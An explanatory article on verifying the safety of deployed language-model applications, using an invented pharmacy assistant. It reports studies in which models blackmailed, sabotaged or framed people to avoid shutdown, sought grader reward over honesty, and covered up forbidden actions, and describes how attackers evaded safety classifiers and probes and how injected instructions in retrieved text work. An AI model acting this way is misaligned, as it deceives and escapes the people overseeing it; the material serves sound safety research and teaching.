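# Verifying model-level safety in deployed AI applications

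## The layers between a base model and an application

A large language model computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next in a passage of text. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Software around the model picks a word or fragment, adds it to the passage and runs the model again, building a reply piece by piece. Chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service agents all work this way, and many of the companies that offer them rent the model from another company.

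A company that builds an application on an AI model cannot tell how its product will behave by reading the application's code. The model's weights largely determine whether an assistant answers a medical question correctly, declines it or makes something up, and nobody can read billions of weights line by line as an engineer reads source code. Verifying model-level safety means gathering evidence that a model's behavior stays within a stated limit, and that it still does so in the product people use.

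Regulators and standards bodies already distinguish models from products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), the ISO and OECD definitions also treat the model as one part of a larger system. Under Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, a model needs other software before it can interact with anyone. An application is the whole product a user interacts with, made up of the model and its prompts, data, tools, filters and code.

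### One message through the stack

An invented pharmacy chain has an assistant on its website. A provider hosts the model, and the pharmacy pays for access. The assistant can look up product labels and issue refunds, and it handles 2 million messages a month. Its most important rule is never to state a dose above the maximum on the product's label. A customer writes that two tablets have not helped her back pain. She asks how many more she can take today and requests a refund for the other box, which arrived crushed.

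1. Application code receives the message, looks up the customer's orders and runs the later steps. The pharmacy's engineers wrote this part, and it is ordinary software.
2. The code places a system prompt before the message. These are standing instructions, the same for every customer, and the dose rule sits among them as an English sentence.
3. A search finds the label of the tablets she bought, and the code pastes its text in. Engineers call this step retrieval.
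4. An input filter scans the assembled text and can stop it.
5. The text goes to the provider's machines, where the model computes a probability for each possible next token, meaning a word or fragment of a word.
6. A sampler draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and sends the longer text back through the model, until a token comes up that marks the end of the reply.
7. An output filter checks the reply and can block it.
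8. If the reply contains a request to use the refund tool, application code carries it out. The model only ever produces text. Money moves because the pharmacy's code acts on that text.

Products differ in the order of these steps, and some skip one. But *FALC* (2026), a guide to forensic investigation of AI systems, points out that even people who believe they are talking directly to a model are using a web interface, input checks and output processing.

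Chance enters at the sampler. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, describe the model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability distribution over the next one. The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it:

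Pr(y | x) = Pr(y₁ | x) × Pr(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × Pr(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1})

The same prompt can produce a harmless reply one time and a harmful one the next. How often this happens depends partly on temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less likely to be chosen. Using the same model weights and prompt, Nazeri and colleagues got no harmful replies at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0.

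The system prompt can change behavior at least as much. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports an experiment in which three commercial models each received four scripted patient cases. Without special instructions, the models' first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions in 9 of the 12 model-case combinations. Adding an instruction to ask first reduced that to zero. Four cases are a small sample, but the direction of the effect is clear.

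For reasons like these, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) defines a deployment as the combination of the model, the pipeline that builds its input, the data it can reach, its tools, the authority it holds, and the people who oversee it. If the pharmacy removed the refund tool, it would eliminate a class of losses without changing the model.

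### What a base model does with a question

A base model has been trained only to predict text, not to answer requests or to be helpful or safe. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) reports that the base version of Google's Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense when given instructions in the format that its chat version expects.

A base model can fail to give usable answers even after extra training on medical text. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) tested Meditron-7B, which had extra training on medical papers and guidelines but none in following instructions. The model gave no valid answer to 23% of prompts from a set of US medical licensing exam questions, and to 99% of prompts from a set of research questions that called for yes, no or maybe. When the exam questions appeared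 exactly as in the original dataset, it got 4% right, while blind guessing among the four options would get 25%. The test allowed only ten tokens per answer, which puts a rambling model at a disadvantage, but such a model would also do badly in an application that needs a usable reply.

A base model may well already have the knowledge an application needs. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each medical calculation and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. By that measure, base models beat their instruction-tuned versions in most categories. One base model solved 62.5% of the dosage problems, while others solved as few as 15%. But a problem counts as solved even if 19 of the 20 answers are wrong, so a high score doesn't show that a model is reliable enough for a pharmacy to use.

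Some base models already refuse some harmful requests, and versions with further training refuse more. Kissane and colleagues found that three small base models refused 48% of 100 harmful requests on average, against 90% for their chat versions. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) measured refusal rates of 21% for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 98 to 99% for two versions with further training. Both teams counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I can't", which is a crude test. Some of the base models may also have learned to refuse from chatbot transcripts or filtered data in their training text.

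These rates depended heavily on how the prompt was framed. In a comment under the post by Kissane and colleagues, one of the researchers reported that Pythia, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests in a bare chat format. When a paragraph describing a polite and helpful assistant came first, it refused all of them, though often by replying that it did not understand. A chat window thus gives a base model a format and perhaps a role to imitate, but not behavior that stays consistent when the wording changes. Post-training, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, exists largely to provide that consistency.

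A model retains knowledge from pretraining after post-training. Du and colleagues mapped where Llama-3.1-8B stores simple facts, such as which country a city is in, and the maps for the base and post-trained versions correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. If post-training affects dangerous knowledge the same way, the assistant still has that knowledge and has learned not to reveal it.

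### Stating a safety property

"The assistant is safe" is not something anyone can check. A model-level safety property is a stated limit on a model's behavior, and it needs a rule S, a kind of input and a number. In its average form, the number is a failure rate:

r(M, D) = Pr[y breaks S], with x drawn from D and y drawn from M given x

D is a distribution of inputs, such as the messages the pharmacy's customers send. M is the model with its sampling settings. The probability accounts for randomness in both the message that arrives and the reply the model samples. A human or automated grader must also decide whether a reply breaks the rule, and the grader can be wrong.

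*Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) reports, for 11 open models, the share of replies to a set of test prompts that contain at least one feature from a list of unsafe features, with no exemption. The models ran without a system prompt or filters, at temperature 0.7, with sampling limited to the 20 most likely tokens at each step. This isolates the behavior that comes from the weights, but few customers will use a model in this setup.

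The worst-case form drops D and looks for the most damaging input:

w(M) = max over all x of Pr[y breaks S], with y drawn from M given x

A low average rate of harmful answers can conceal much higher rates on some questions. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions. Without reference material, the models chose an answer that could lead to serious harm 12% of the time. On each of the 15 most dangerous questions, between 53% and 97% of the models did so. A hospital whose patients raised those 15 questions would see a rate far above 12%.

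Nobody can compute the worst case by trying every reply, either. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single prompt has 10 to the power of 1,000 possible replies of 200 tokens. Most models also can't guarantee that a reply will never occur, because the final step of the calculation gives every token a probability above zero. Unless the sampler cuts off the unlikely tokens, every reply is possible, including the overdose. The pharmacy therefore has to replace "never" with a very small probability or rely on something outside the model to enforce it.

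How small depends on D. At one failure per million messages, the pharmacy would expect two a month. Suppose that 5% of the month's messages, or 100,000, concern dosing, and that the assistant overstates the maximum in 1 of every 10,000 of those, giving ten dangerous replies a month. Measured over all messages, the rate is 1 in 200,000, which is 20 times lower, but the harm is the same. Rates like these are easy to miss in testing. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shows that a model that counts as safe can still produce harmful outputs at the scale of real use, even if they are rare.

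An average error rate is enough only where no single error does unacceptable damage, which is true of wrong opening hours but not of a wrong dose of a strong painkiller. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) makes this an explicit premise. Its argument works only for low-stakes settings, and only if the error rate does not rise once the system is in use.

### Measuring, showing and choosing the property

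People use "evaluation", "verification" and "validation" loosely, but the terms have different meanings. Evaluation measures a model by running it on some inputs and counting failures. Verification means showing that a stated property holds, and an evaluation may be part of the evidence. Validation means showing that it was the right property to ask for.

The pharmacy's rule could pass verification and fail validation. Two cold remedies may both contain paracetamol, and an assistant could correctly quote the maximum dose on each label to a customer who then takes both, and so takes too much. The right rule also depends on the application. In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025), who test chatbots for Singapore's government, give the example of a refund chatbot that should not discuss self-harm at all. A standard safety classifier would wrongly pass a kind and sensible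 reply about self-harm from that chatbot.

Once the property is fixed, verification has to answer three questions:

1. Did the model that somebody evaluated have the property?
2. Is the model that now answers customers that same model?
3. Does the property hold inside this application?

The provider is best placed to determine whether the evaluated model had the property, but its tests will rarely have used this pharmacy's labels or its customers' phrasing. The pharmacy cannot easily tell from outside whether the served model is the same one, since a provider can make a silent update, a change to the running system that it does not publicly tie to a version and date. A good result for the model alone also may not carry over to the application. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) observes that most safety evaluations test isolated prompts and replies, without the interface or the users of a real product.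 Earlier studies reviewed by Goh and colleagues found that adding retrieval or making small changes to a system prompt can make a model less safe.

### Does safety belong to the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that the model is the wrong place to start, because whether an output does harm usually depends on context that a malicious user can hide from the model. Their main example is a phishing email, which is an ordinary email urging someone to click a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse ordinary emails too. Stricter training therefore blocks innocent users without stopping attackers, and they would put most defenses where attacks arrive, in email scanners and lists of blocked sites.

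They allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are wrong however they are used. They also limit the claim mainly to misuse. It doesn't cover overreliance on flawed medical advice, a problem for which they write that "studying models makes sense".

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures work best at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, so blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, because Cullen discusses where to intervene, while Narayanan and Kapoor mostly discuss what information a model can have.

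The refund tool supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. No amount of training will let a model tell from the words alone whether "My box arrived crushed" is true. The pharmacy's code has to protect against fraud by checking order records, limiting refund amounts and perhaps requesting a photograph.

The dose rule is different because a grader with the reply and the label can see whether the reply breaks the rule without knowing the customer's intentions. The pharmacy or the provider can give the model a correct label and a question, repeat this many thousands of times, and count the replies that recommend an overdose. That count is a property of the model in the sense of the formula above. It also depends on the prompt and the settings, and the forum post *AI as systems not just models* points out that a model produces nothing without them, but the tester can write them down and hold them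 fixed.

The count still does not show whether the application is safe, because the search may fetch the wrong label. In the radiology study by Wind and colleagues, dangerous errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6% when models were given a short, correct explanation written by a clinician for each question, but only to 9.6% when a search engine supplied the material. The conditions under which a model ran accounted for 45% of the variation in dangerous errors, and the model's family for 8%. These two figures probably overstate the importance of context. The clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote the explanations, which no real deployment can match, and a single family can include both tiny and very large models, whose differences the 8% leaves out. Even with good evidence in the prompt, the dangerous error rate was still 2.6%, and those errors are hard to blame on the search.

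Some invented numbers show how the parts combine. Suppose the search returns the wrong label for 1% of the 100,000 dosing questions a month, and the model states too high a dose in a fifth of those cases, producing 200 bad replies. Suppose it also makes that error once in every 10,000 questions when the label is right, which adds about ten. If the output filter catches nine in ten of each kind, about 21 overdoses reach customers every month, 20 of them because of a wrong label. Halving the model's error rate on correct labels would prevent one of these every two months, while halving the number of wrong labels the search returns would prevent ten every month. The model could achieve the same reduction if it missed half as many labels that belong to a different product, an ability that is again in the weights.

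## How training puts safe behavior into the weights

Whether a model quotes the maximum dose correctly, or notices that a label belongs to another product, depends on its training. A training program runs the model on an example, computes a score, and works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have improved that score. It adjusts all the weights a little in the better direction, then repeats this with the next example. Developers choose the examples and the score, not the individual weights, and they use these to make a model safer in four main ways: they remove hazardous text from the pretraining data, show the model good answers, reward good answers that the model produces itself, and train it on a written description of how it should behave.

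### Filtering the pretraining data

Pretraining scores the model by the probability it gave to the token that came next. If a developer first filters passages on a hazardous subject out of the data, training never moves the weights toward predicting those passages.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested token filtering on medicine, a harmless stand-in for subjects such as bioweapons. They used a classifier to mark the medical tokens in a large collection of educational web pages. They then trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights that either saw those tokens but weren't trained to predict them, or never saw them. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models did about as well as guessing, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. With the medical tokens removed, the largest model predicted medical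 text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When the researchers removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Filtering worked better as the models grew, although 1.8 billion weights is small for a commercial model.

Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. Some earlier work on toxic language had found the opposite effect, where a model that lacks knowledge of a subject is worse at recognizing what to refuse.

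A low exam score doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge, because the model may be withholding it. A stronger test is to try to train the knowledge back in. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on models of 6.9 billion weights whose training data had been filtered to contain little text related to biological threats. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, while safety methods applied after pretraining have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen. The researchers published the models, the data and the filter, so anyone can repeat the test. Outsiders usually can't run it on a closed model and have to rely on the model's answers.

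The filtered models could still use hazardous information that someone put in the prompt. An application with a search tool constantly adds new information to the prompt, so filtering alone doesn't determine what the application can reveal. Filtering is also unsuitable for the pharmacy's dose rule, because the assistant needs medical knowledge to notice a wrong label.

### Supervised fine-tuning on example answers

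In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on pairs of a prompt x and a good answer y written by a person or another model. The score is the same as in pretraining but counts only the answer's tokens, so it measures Pr(y | x), the probability of the whole answer given the prompt.

For the pharmacy, a training example might pair the question about back pain and the product's label with an answer that quotes the limit. Each training step makes that answer more probable and, since probabilities add up to one, makes other answers less probable overall. But this training doesn't test what the model would write on its own, so a particular bad answer can remain likely without being detected.

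Developers also have to find out by experiment whether the training affects prompts unlike the examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports Anthropic's experiments on its model Claude Sonnet 4. The tests were honeypots, fictional scenarios in which the model works on its own with tools such as email and can reach its goal, or avoid a shutdown, by doing something unethical. It could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically 22% of the time. The team then fine-tuned copies of it on different data and reran the tests.

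| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Rate of taking the bait |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, with answers that don't take the bait | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, with answers that also reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, in larger quantity | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

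The advice data was very different from the test, since a user faced the dilemma instead of the model and there were no tools. Even so, 3 million tokens of it improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of honeypots, and the resulting model also did best on a broader automated audit of misbehavior. Honeypot training improved the honeypot results without a matching improvement in the audit. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because the test that found a problem can then no longer detect it. Anthropic had used it on a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

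The quality of the answers mattered as much as their subject. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. Without that step, the model took the opportunity to misbehave 19% of the time instead of about 1%. An outsider who knows only that a developer fine-tuned a model on ethical advice can't tell which of these two models the training produced.

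### Reinforcement learning from ratings

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The grader can be a reward model, which developers train on many human judgments about which of two answers is better. It can also be a language model that applies written rules, or an ordinary program that checks whether generated code passes its tests. The standard objective is:

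maximize E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

- π is the policy, meaning the model during this training. It gives a probability π(y | x) to each answer y to a prompt x.
- r(x, y) is the reward, the grader's score for that answer.
- E is the average over the training prompts and over answers that the policy samples.
- π_ref is the reference, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, usually after supervised fine-tuning.
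- KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the policy's own answers, and it is zero if nothing has changed.
- β sets how much reward an answer must bring to justify a given amount of movement.

Without the KL term, the model could drift into odd text that happens to score well with an imperfect grader. With it, the best possible policy has a simple form:

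π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. That factor is never zero for a finite reward, so an answer that was possible before training remains possible afterward, however low its reward.

Developers often combine several rewards, and the weighting can decide what the model does. Suppose that the pharmacy's customer can get one of two replies. The careful reply gives the maximum on the label and suggests talking to a pharmacist. The reckless reply tells her that she can safely take more. Customers in pain like to hear that, so they rate the careful reply 0.4 and the reckless one 0.9. An automated grader that checks the label gives them 1 and 0. The provider puts a weight w on the label grader:

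r = (1 − w) × customer rating + w × label score

The careful reply then earns 0.4 + 0.6w and the reckless reply 0.9 − 0.9w. These are equal at w = 1/3. With any smaller weight, training pushes the model toward overdoses even though one of its graders penalizes them. If the reference model gives the reckless reply 10% of the time, the formula yields these shares of reckless replies after training:

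| Weight on the label grader | β = 0.05 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0.2 | 86% | 20% |
| w = 0.5 | 0.07% | 3.9% |

A large β keeps the model close to the reference, which limits both the damage from bad weights and the benefit of good ones. If the pharmacy got 100,000 questions like this one a month, even the best result in the table would mean about 75 reckless replies. Real training runs don't reach the exact optimum, but the same trade-off applies. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after rewards that included users' ratings helped make the model flatter people.

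Outsiders rarely learn how a developer weighted the rewards or what value of β it used, and they can't determine either from the finished model. A developer may publish a curve showing that reward rose during training, but those scores come from the same grader the model was trained against. If that grader misses some faults, the curve can rise while the model gets worse.

### Training on a written specification

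Some developers write a document describing how a model should act and why, and use it in training. Anthropic calls its document for Claude a constitution. The document can supply the rules for a grader in reinforcement learning, or guide the writing of example answers, as it did for the advice data. Developers can also use synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a language model writes thousands of articles and stories that describe or illustrate the document's contents, and the developers train on them as if they were ordinary pretraining text. This mainly changes what the model treats as true or likely, including how an AI in a given situation would behave.

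Kutasov and colleagues had reason to think this would help. Safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, and the researchers concluded that in the honeypots the model was reverting to patterns from pretraining, which includes plenty of science fiction about treacherous machines. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

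A model might learn to recite a constitution without acting on it. The experiments give some evidence against this, since models that recalled the text better also tended to do better on the blackmail test. But the models answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think. An outsider can check a model's behavior against the published specification, but the document itself only states what the developer wanted.

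The improvements lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, but that round was an undemanding test because it used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness. Most reinforcement learning for a commercial model rewards other things, such as working code. In a separate project, Anthropic had AI agents develop safety training but did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

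Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, gave a less hopeful summary in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. He also mentioned cases in which Claude and other systems aimed cyber exploits at real people or tried to cover up forbidden actions. This account is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that the effects of training on some data can carry over to some unfamiliar tests, in models from 2025. The effects of training on their honeypot data mostly did not carry over. If carrying over is the exception, a provider that relies on it should show results from situations that were absent from the training data. For the pharmacy, those situations should include retrieved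 labels and a refund tool.

### When a model learns to please the grader

A model can earn a high reward either by doing what its developer wants or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, both strategies lead to the same answers and scores, so training can't favor one over the other. Researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader.

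*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the strategies apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, changed a model's beliefs about its grader and checked whether its behavior followed. They trained one copy of the model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with those preferences swapped. Both copies then did a coding task that tempted them to break an explicit promise in order to finish. The first copy should keep the promise more often if the model follows its developer, and the second copy should keep it more often if the model seeks reward.

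The researchers applied this to checkpoints, saved versions of the weights, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. At an earlier checkpoint, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing broke its promise 40% of the time, against 24% for the other copy. At a late checkpoint the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A similar trend appeared across 14 coding tests on matters as trivial as the choice between single and double quotation marks, though its strength varied. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership and left out the grader, the results changed comparatively little over the run.

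The method seems sound on coding tasks. When Højmark and colleagues deliberately trained models to please a known party, the method identified the right party. But the o3 training run was meant to improve capability and included no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that customers used. The effect may also not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a forum post about a course project, vigji (2026) reports trying to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and not finding it.

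There is a theoretical reason to expect large training runs to favor reward-seeking. Suppose a run consists of 10,000 exercises spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. Training has about 1,000 chances to reinforce a trick that works for only one kind of task, and up to 10,000 chances to reinforce the general habit of working out what the grader wants. If the same number of exercises covers 100 kinds of task, the chances to reinforce each narrow trick fall to about 100, while those for the general habit stay the same. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that more varied training at fixed compute favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, a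 forum post, reaches a similar result with a toy model in which enough variety lets reward-seeking reasoning take over even if it was very rare at the start.

This complicates Kutasov and colleagues' recommendation to vary the training. When they added descriptions of unneeded tools and more varied system prompts to their harmlessness exercises, behavior on the honeypots improved faster. Both findings may well be right, because varied training favors general strategies, and these include both behaving well and pleasing the grader. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in exercises that reward cheating.

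In ordinary use, the pharmacy could not distinguish between an assistant that quotes the right dose because it expects someone to check and one that does so for the customer's sake. Their behavior would differ only when the first assistant believed no one would check the conversation.

### What an account of training can prove

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives one developer's account of safety training. Beam's developers removed duplicates, unnecessary personal data and sexual material from the pretraining text. They trained a separate safety model from the pretrained model, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on data about the principles it should follow. They then combined it with another model that had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning, using distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate the outputs of its teachers.

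The report describes filters for individual harms as future work, so Beam may still contain knowledge of poisons, for example. The safety training also shaped a teacher model rather than the student model that users get. A good test result for the teacher would not show that the student had learned the same restraint, especially where the two teachers would have answered differently, so the student has to be tested directly.

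A provider's account of its safety training can also show where a model may fail. Someone who knew that the safety data for Claude 4 contained almost no tool use would have had good reason to test the model with tools. If the provider doesn't mention training on retrieved documents, the pharmacy should test what happens when the search returns the wrong label.

No one can calculate a model's failure rate from a description of its training. Kutasov and colleagues knew exactly what was in their data, but they had to run the model to learn that 10,000 examples of good behavior lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%, which surprised them. A developer's account also doesn't prove that the training took place as described or that it produced the model customers now use. Published data and checkpoints let outsiders check part of the account, and they allowed a course participant to test Olmo 3 for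 reward-seeking without asking its developer for access.

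## Safeguards that run around the model

Training can't rule out a dangerous answer, so companies add safeguards. These are components outside the weights that restrict what reaches the model, what leaves it, or what it can do. An application like the pharmacy's can use five kinds.

| Safeguard | What goes in | What comes out | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt rule | The application's own rules, such as the dose limit | A reply that should follow them | The model follows some other text instead |
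| Input classifier | The message, sometimes with retrieved text | A score, then pass or block | It blocks harmless questions on sensitive subjects |
| Output classifier | The reply, sometimes with the conversation | A score, then pass or block | It lacks the context that makes a reply dangerous |
| Activation probe | Numbers that the model computes internally while processing text | A score, then pass, block or a closer check | A long text drowns out a short harmful passage |
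| Tool permission | The action the model requests and the customer's verified identity | Run, refuse or ask a person | It allows more than the task needs |

### Rules in the system prompt

The pharmacy's rules, the customer's question and the product label all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, with markers showing where each passage came from. Developers train models to give priority to the provider's rules, then the application's system prompt, then the user's requests. Retrieved pages and tool results rank last, and the model should treat them as information and ignore any instructions they contain. If the customer says she is a nurse and asks the assistant to disregard the label, the assistant should still follow the pharmacy's rule. If a retrieved page contains an instruction to refund every order, the assistant should not act on it.

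The model learned this ranking in training. No code enforces it, so it sometimes fails, as the dose rule does. A prompt rule takes almost no effort to add, but it can't force the model to comply. Editing one sentence of the prompt can also worsen answers unrelated to that sentence.

### How current classifiers work

A classifier is usually a smaller language model that scores how likely a text is to break a policy. Ordinary code then blocks any text that scores above a threshold. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a different design, in which the classifier receives the written policy together with the text, so a company can change a rule without retraining the classifier.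 OpenAI tested the classifier with several policies at once and counted a result as correct only if it was right under all of them.

The pharmacy could write its dose rule as such a policy, but the classifier would also need the label, because "Two more today is fine" is safe for one product and dangerous for another. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a similar weakness in Anthropic's earlier system, which had one classifier for prompts and another that read replies alone. Attackers got past it by scattering a request across harmless-looking text, or by getting the model to answer in terms that made sense only alongside the question. The researchers replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which scores the reply every few tokens as the model writes it, together with the conversation before it.

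The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run. To reduce that cost, a cascade uses a cheap classifier to check every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anyone. In the final version, the first stage is a probe that sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the decision on those exchanges combines the scores of both stages.

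Paid testers tried to break each version. The researchers counted a breach as serious when a single attack drew answers to more than five of eight weapons questions and each answer was at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Attempts | Serious breaches | Computing cost, earlier system = 100 | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
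| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The savings in computing are certain, but the gains in robustness are less so because there were so few breaches. If the exchange classifier were no better than the system it replaced, and each attempt had the same small chance of success, a split at least as favorable as 13 to 2 would occur about one time in four. Experts outside the paid program also found attacks on the two-stage cascade that worked across all the questions, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

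The first version of the method increased refusals and running costs much more. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. If the earlier system in the table added about the same percentage, the newest one adds less than 1%.

### Probes that read the model's activity

While a model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a very small classifier that reads them. The simplest kind multiplies each token's activations x by learned weights w, averages the results over all n tokens, and flags the text if the average exceeds a threshold τ:

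(1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) > τ

The probe uses activations the model already computes, so it adds almost no extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

Averaging a probe's token scores fails on long inputs. Suppose that 20 harmful tokens score +10 each and every harmless token scores −1. The average is about +6.3 in a message of 30 tokens but about −1 in a document of 10,000, so the probe misses the harmful content. Using the highest single score avoids this, but then one odd token can cause a false alarm. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested one probe of that kind that caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The design they selected averages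 scores within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

Researchers compared their probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to act as a classifier, on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks.

| Result | Averaging probe | Window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed short attacks | 14% | 9% | 9% |
| Missed attacks inside long inputs | 99% | 3% | 6% |
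| Missed attacks built up over several turns | 63% | 26% | 14% |
| Missed attacks that another model had disguised | 48% | 42% | 21% |
| Flagged ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flagged harmless security questions | 11% | 7% | 14% |

The window probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as the language model. Sending Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain gave a lower overall error than using either alone, although the error bars are wide. Google now uses probes informed by this work in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defense, and the table's results for disguised attacks support this.

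Only a company that runs the model can attach a probe, so the pharmacy depends on its provider for this safeguard. The provider also has to retest the probe whenever the weights change, because a probe is fitted to one model's activations.

### Limits on tools and permissions

The check on the refund tool is ordinary code. It receives the refund that the model requested, such as $12 on a particular order, and the customer's identity, verified at login. It pays only if the order is hers, she paid at least that amount, and the pharmacy hasn't already refunded it. If a persuasive message gets the model to request a refund that fails any of these conditions, the code still won't pay it.

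The check works only if the facts it uses are correct. If the code takes the customer's identity from the model's request instead of the login, a misled model can supply someone else's. Overly broad permissions are a more common fault. An engineer in a hurry might give the assistant a general database account, which lets it change addresses and prescriptions when it only needs to read orders. A set of limits can also be incomplete. A cap of $20 per refund still allows 500 refunds, or $10,000, in one night unless another rule caps the total. Engineers can prove for some limits of this kind that no sequence of requests will break them.

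Permissions don't help with the dose rule, because the model can state a dose without using a tool. The pharmacy could instead have code copy the maximum dose from the label into the reply. The model would then write only the surrounding sentences, though these could still contradict the copied number.

### Why rare violations make filters expensive

Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 messages are violations, and that a filter catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages.

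- It stops 100 × 0.95 = 95 violations and misses 5.
- It blocks 999,900 × 0.005, or about 5,000, harmless messages.

Fewer than 2% of the blocked messages are violations. In general, if a share v of messages are violations, the filter catches a share c of them, and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then the share of blocks that are correct is:

v × c / (v × c + (1 − v) × f)

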